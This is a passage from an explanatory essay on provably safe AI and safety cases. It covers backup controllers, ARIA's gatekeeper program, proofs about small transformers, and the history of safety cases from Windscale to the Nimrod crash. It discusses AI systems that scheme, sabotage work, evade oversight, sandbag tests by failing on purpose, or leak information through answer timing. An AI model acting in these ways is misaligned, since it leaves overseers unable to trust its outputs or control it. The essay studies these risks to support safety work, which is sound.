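Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, when a factory could have added a hidden flaw. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular machine. People would then have to trust whoever made and inspected that hardware.

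### Backup systems and the word "guaranteed"

Ammann supplements the world model with a backup controller. For example, an advanced AI system might run an electrical grid efficiently, while a simpler controller could run it safely but wastefully. The verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead that the simpler controller could still bring the grid back to safety, rather than prove that the AI system will always be safe. If the AI system is about to put the grid in a state where that would no longer be possible, the simpler controller takes over. Another program compares the grid's behavior with the world model's predictions and switches to the simpler controller if they diverge.

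Hatfield-Dodds likes this kind of monitoring, but replied to Ammann that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is only partly right, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring can show that it is wrong. But customers who hear "guaranteed" may not realize that the guarantee is conditional. Another commenter, who works on these methods, thought the name was a mistake for the same reason. He compared the approach to a slice of Swiss cheese, one of several layers of protection that each have holes.

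Ammann also proposes a way to stop a clever AI system from hiding something harmful or manipulative in a correct solution. The system would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the time the system takes to answer could convey more, and that the bits add up over many questions. Another asked how much valuable work consists of problems with a single correct answer. An essay, a medical plan or a piece of software usually has many acceptable versions.

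Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, since she sees no practical way to specify safety for open-ended conversation. She thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other fields that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite such closed fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. He called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Someone replied that the paper was less than a year old. That was fair at the time, but it did not address his complaint that supporters switch subjects. A verified grid would make it harder for an AI system to cause a blackout, but would do little to show that a general-purpose assistant is safe.

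### What proofs about neural networks have cost

Proofs about a neural network itself are even harder. Hatfield-Dodds says that a model with a few billion parameters is small by current standards but far too large for existing verification tools. Engineers also can't treat its parameters as exact real numbers, because computers round them, which can cause errors.

*Compact Proofs*, a 2024 study by Jason Gross and colleagues, tested how far such proofs could go. The researchers trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate the network is by trying all of them. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that used an understanding of how the network works. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally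 established a lower minimum accuracy, but the researchers could prove a higher minimum when they understood the network better.

Even the efficient proofs took a lot of computation, and the amount grew almost with the cube of the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each piece of input. A network a hundred times as wide would need close to a million times as much computation. These networks also had only one layer and a task that anyone can specify in one sentence. One specialist in applying formal methods to AI security regards the study as roughly a negative result and has given up on proofs about large networks. Ammann does not seek guarantees about large models either. Both would rather have AI systems produce something simpler that people can verify.

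Hatfield-Dodds approves of using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace work on the safety of the AI systems themselves. Ordinary programs are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, using a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for a robot's next action and send the answer to the robot.

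### How the programs stand in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds, planned the largest test of guaranteed safe AI. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. ARIA hoped to demonstrate one in at least one narrow field.

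In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the selection for the program's machine-learning work and would build a broader set of tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as canceled. Under the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA is funding open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. It wants to show that the tools are valuable in cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, who started the program, is now an adviser.

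ARIA says it made the change because of rapid AI progress, so the change does not show that a gatekeeper is impossible. But the agency has moved away from the part that skeptics such as Hatfield-Dodds doubted most and toward what they already supported.

AI has also made proofs about software easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems given a specification and asked to write both a program and its proof succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then. Tegmark's team is trying to verify the messaging app Signal. Lummis (2026), in the seminar announcement *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, cautions that the most impressive AI proofs have been of mathematical theorems, and that the same techniques do not carry over directly to software. None of this progress establishes whether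 a world model is right.

Omohundro blames much of the shortage of verified software on computer scientists' attitudes. In his comment on Ammann's post, he calls the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis a tragic peak of skepticism about formal methods that set computer science back by decades. The paper may well have discouraged people, but the amount of work verification takes explains the shortage at least as well. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If the work was the main obstacle, verified software should now spread quickly, whatever people think of the 1979 paper.

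### When trial and error is good enough

People build most things safely without theorems. In an online discussion between two alignment researchers, one gave an example of how an imperfect method can be better. Someone will flip a coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You could easily build a machine that reports each flip with a 1% chance of error. You could also try to build a perfect machine, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The imperfect machine would give you the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% if you tried to build the perfect one and guessed when you failed.

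The other researcher agreed that imperfect methods are often fine, but thought that failures would be too damaging to rely on trial and error when sending a spacecraft to Mars or building a superintelligence. Experiments on weaker systems still help, but people need a theory to know which results will carry over. On this view, theorems are most valuable when a single failure would be unacceptable and nobody can test the real system safely. A participant in another discussion replied that anyone who thinks there is only one chance should look for ways to get more. That is good advice when developers can follow it, for example by releasing a system gradually or testing it where it can do little damage.

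The first two researchers also disagreed about whether a proof that a bridge is safe could cover unknown dangers. Wind or marching feet can make a bridge swing harder and harder if they push at its natural frequency, which is called resonance. One researcher thought that a proof written before anyone knew about resonance would have left it out. The other answered that a proof covering every force up to a certain strength, at every relevant frequency, would still have ruled out collapse from resonance. Whether a proof covers unknown dangers therefore depends on how broad its assumptions are.

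Omohundro wants engineers to write their rules for bridges in Lean, so that AI systems can prove their designs comply. A critic answered that, if he wanted to, he could easily design a bridge that followed all the rules and still fell down. The rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, so a proof that a design follows them would be less reassuring if the designer were a hostile AI system.

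### Where safety cases come from

Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a "positive safety case", which could rest on theory, experiments or both. A proof can therefore be one piece of evidence in a safety case. Their simpler example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, from which they conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But by the usual 95% standard, a million miles without a failure rules out only rates above about three per million miles. The result might also stop applying if human drivers got used to these cars and drove more aggressively around them.

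Safety cases grew out of Britain's nuclear industry. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the government began to license nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain also required safety cases for offshore oil platforms. In aviation, the British armed forces and European air traffic services use safety cases, while airliner manufacturers mostly have to follow detailed standards. A safety case gives the operator more freedom than detailed standards do, because any convincing argument is acceptable, but someone has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

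Most safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims support a larger one. Here is a short imaginary case for releasing an AI model, loosely similar to a template that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published with colleagues in 2024:

1. Claim: releasing the model will not noticeably raise the risk of a serious cyberattack on a power company.
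2. Argument: most attackers cannot turn a known software flaw into a working attack on industrial equipment, so the model would raise the risk only if it could do this for them.
3. Smaller claim: the model cannot do it.
4. Evidence: the model failed all 50 test tasks, and specialists who spent two weeks trying to improve its performance failed too.

A reader can now see the argument's weak points. If the tests resemble real attacks, 50 failures in a row show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 6% of the time. But an attacker with a 6% chance per attempt would have about an even chance of succeeding within twelve attempts. The argument also assumes that the model could not help an attacker in other ways, such as by writing convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords.

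### Safety cases for AI

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published arguments of this kind in 2025. DeepMind's was about *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Mary Phuong and colleagues gave models five tests of whether they could get around oversight and eleven tests of how well they understood their own situation. No model showed a worrying level of either ability, and the researchers offered this as evidence that those models could not scheme effectively. In its report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning.

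An argument that a model is unable to do harm gets weaker as models improve. Researchers at the AI Security Institute therefore sketched a different argument in May 2025, for a future system that developers train through debate. In debate, copies of the system point out flaws in each other's answers, and a judge decides who is right. The sketch makes four main claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
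2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while people use it.
4. People will use it only where some mistakes are tolerable.

Mathematicians can contribute most to the second claim, by proving that honesty is a winning strategy under stated assumptions. The other claims mostly need experiments and decisions about how to use the system. The sketch also includes a useful list of research problems that people would have to solve before the case could work, so nobody could yet use the sketch to justify a real system.

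### The case for the defense

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is the crash of a British Nimrod, a military patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The plane's safety case, which the manufacturer had finished only the year before, did not identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an official review, found in 2009 that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He recommended calling such documents "risk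 cases" to remind people to look for risks.

One disaster does not show how often safety cases go wrong, and there is little controlled evidence about whether they prevent accidents. But AI companies have the same incentives as the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case, and also face competitors who may release a model first.

Authors can counter the bias by listing *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument could fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, divided them into three kinds, which apply to the imaginary case as follows:

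| What the defeater attacks | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A customer gets the model to write a working attack | Withdraw the model and find out why the tests missed this |
| The evidence | The test software marked successful attacks as failures | Have people grade a sample by hand |
| The step from evidence to claim | The model recognized the tests and failed on purpose | Train a copy to do as well as it can and test that |

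They suggested measuring confidence by how many of the listed defeaters people have ruled out. This rewards authors for listing few defeaters. Someone who thinks of three weak objections and answers them all would score higher than someone who thinks of twenty and answers eighteen. The list is still valuable because readers can add to it, and outsiders who would gain from finding a flaw are likely to add more than the authors did.

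### Writing a safety case in formal logic

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, separates a safety case's logic from its evidence. If authors write the reasoning steps so that the conclusion follows from the premises, software can check those steps. Reviewers can then focus on whether the evidence supports the premises, which software can't decide.

In "Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?" (2015), the safety researcher Patrick Graydon surveyed proposals of this kind and found little evidence that formal logic makes safety cases better, or that the improvement would be worth the cost. Formal logic may also make them worse, because many of the engineers, pilots and managers who could spot a false premise can't read it. Graydon proposed experiments to settle the question. He and his colleague Michael Holloway later showed that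 published methods for calculating how confident people should be in a safety case could give implausible results.

The review of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming gives some support to both men. The argument's main claim was broader than its reasoning supported. Software could have caught this gap, because the conclusion did not follow from the premises, but two attentive readers found it without formal logic. No logic checker could have determined whether DeepMind's tests really measure the ability to scheme. Formal logic is therefore most likely to help with long cases that have many branches, especially if the authors also keep a plain-English version.

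### Who decides whether the argument is good enough

Anyone who has the checker can confirm that the steps of a proof follow. Competitors and hostile governments could do so without trusting one another, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues think proofs could help with international agreements. People still have to judge the world model and the specification, and different groups should make these judgments. Biologists can say whether a model of viruses is accurate, but they have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to decide that together. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the process to drug regulation, in which companies have to satisfy experts appointed by the government.

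With a safety case, people also have to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. This takes more expertise, and two competent reviewers may disagree, so the verdict depends a lot on who reviews the case. Britain's nuclear regulator employs its own specialists and can refuse to let a plant operate. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their arguments are good enough, and often choose which outsiders may see the details. Some outside judgment is beginning, because companies that signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have to send regulators a report explaining why the risks of their most capable models are acceptable.

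Hiring an independent reviewer does not solve the problem by itself. The Nimrod project had QinetiQ as its reviewer, but Haddon-Cave found that the company had endorsed the safety case without checking it properly.
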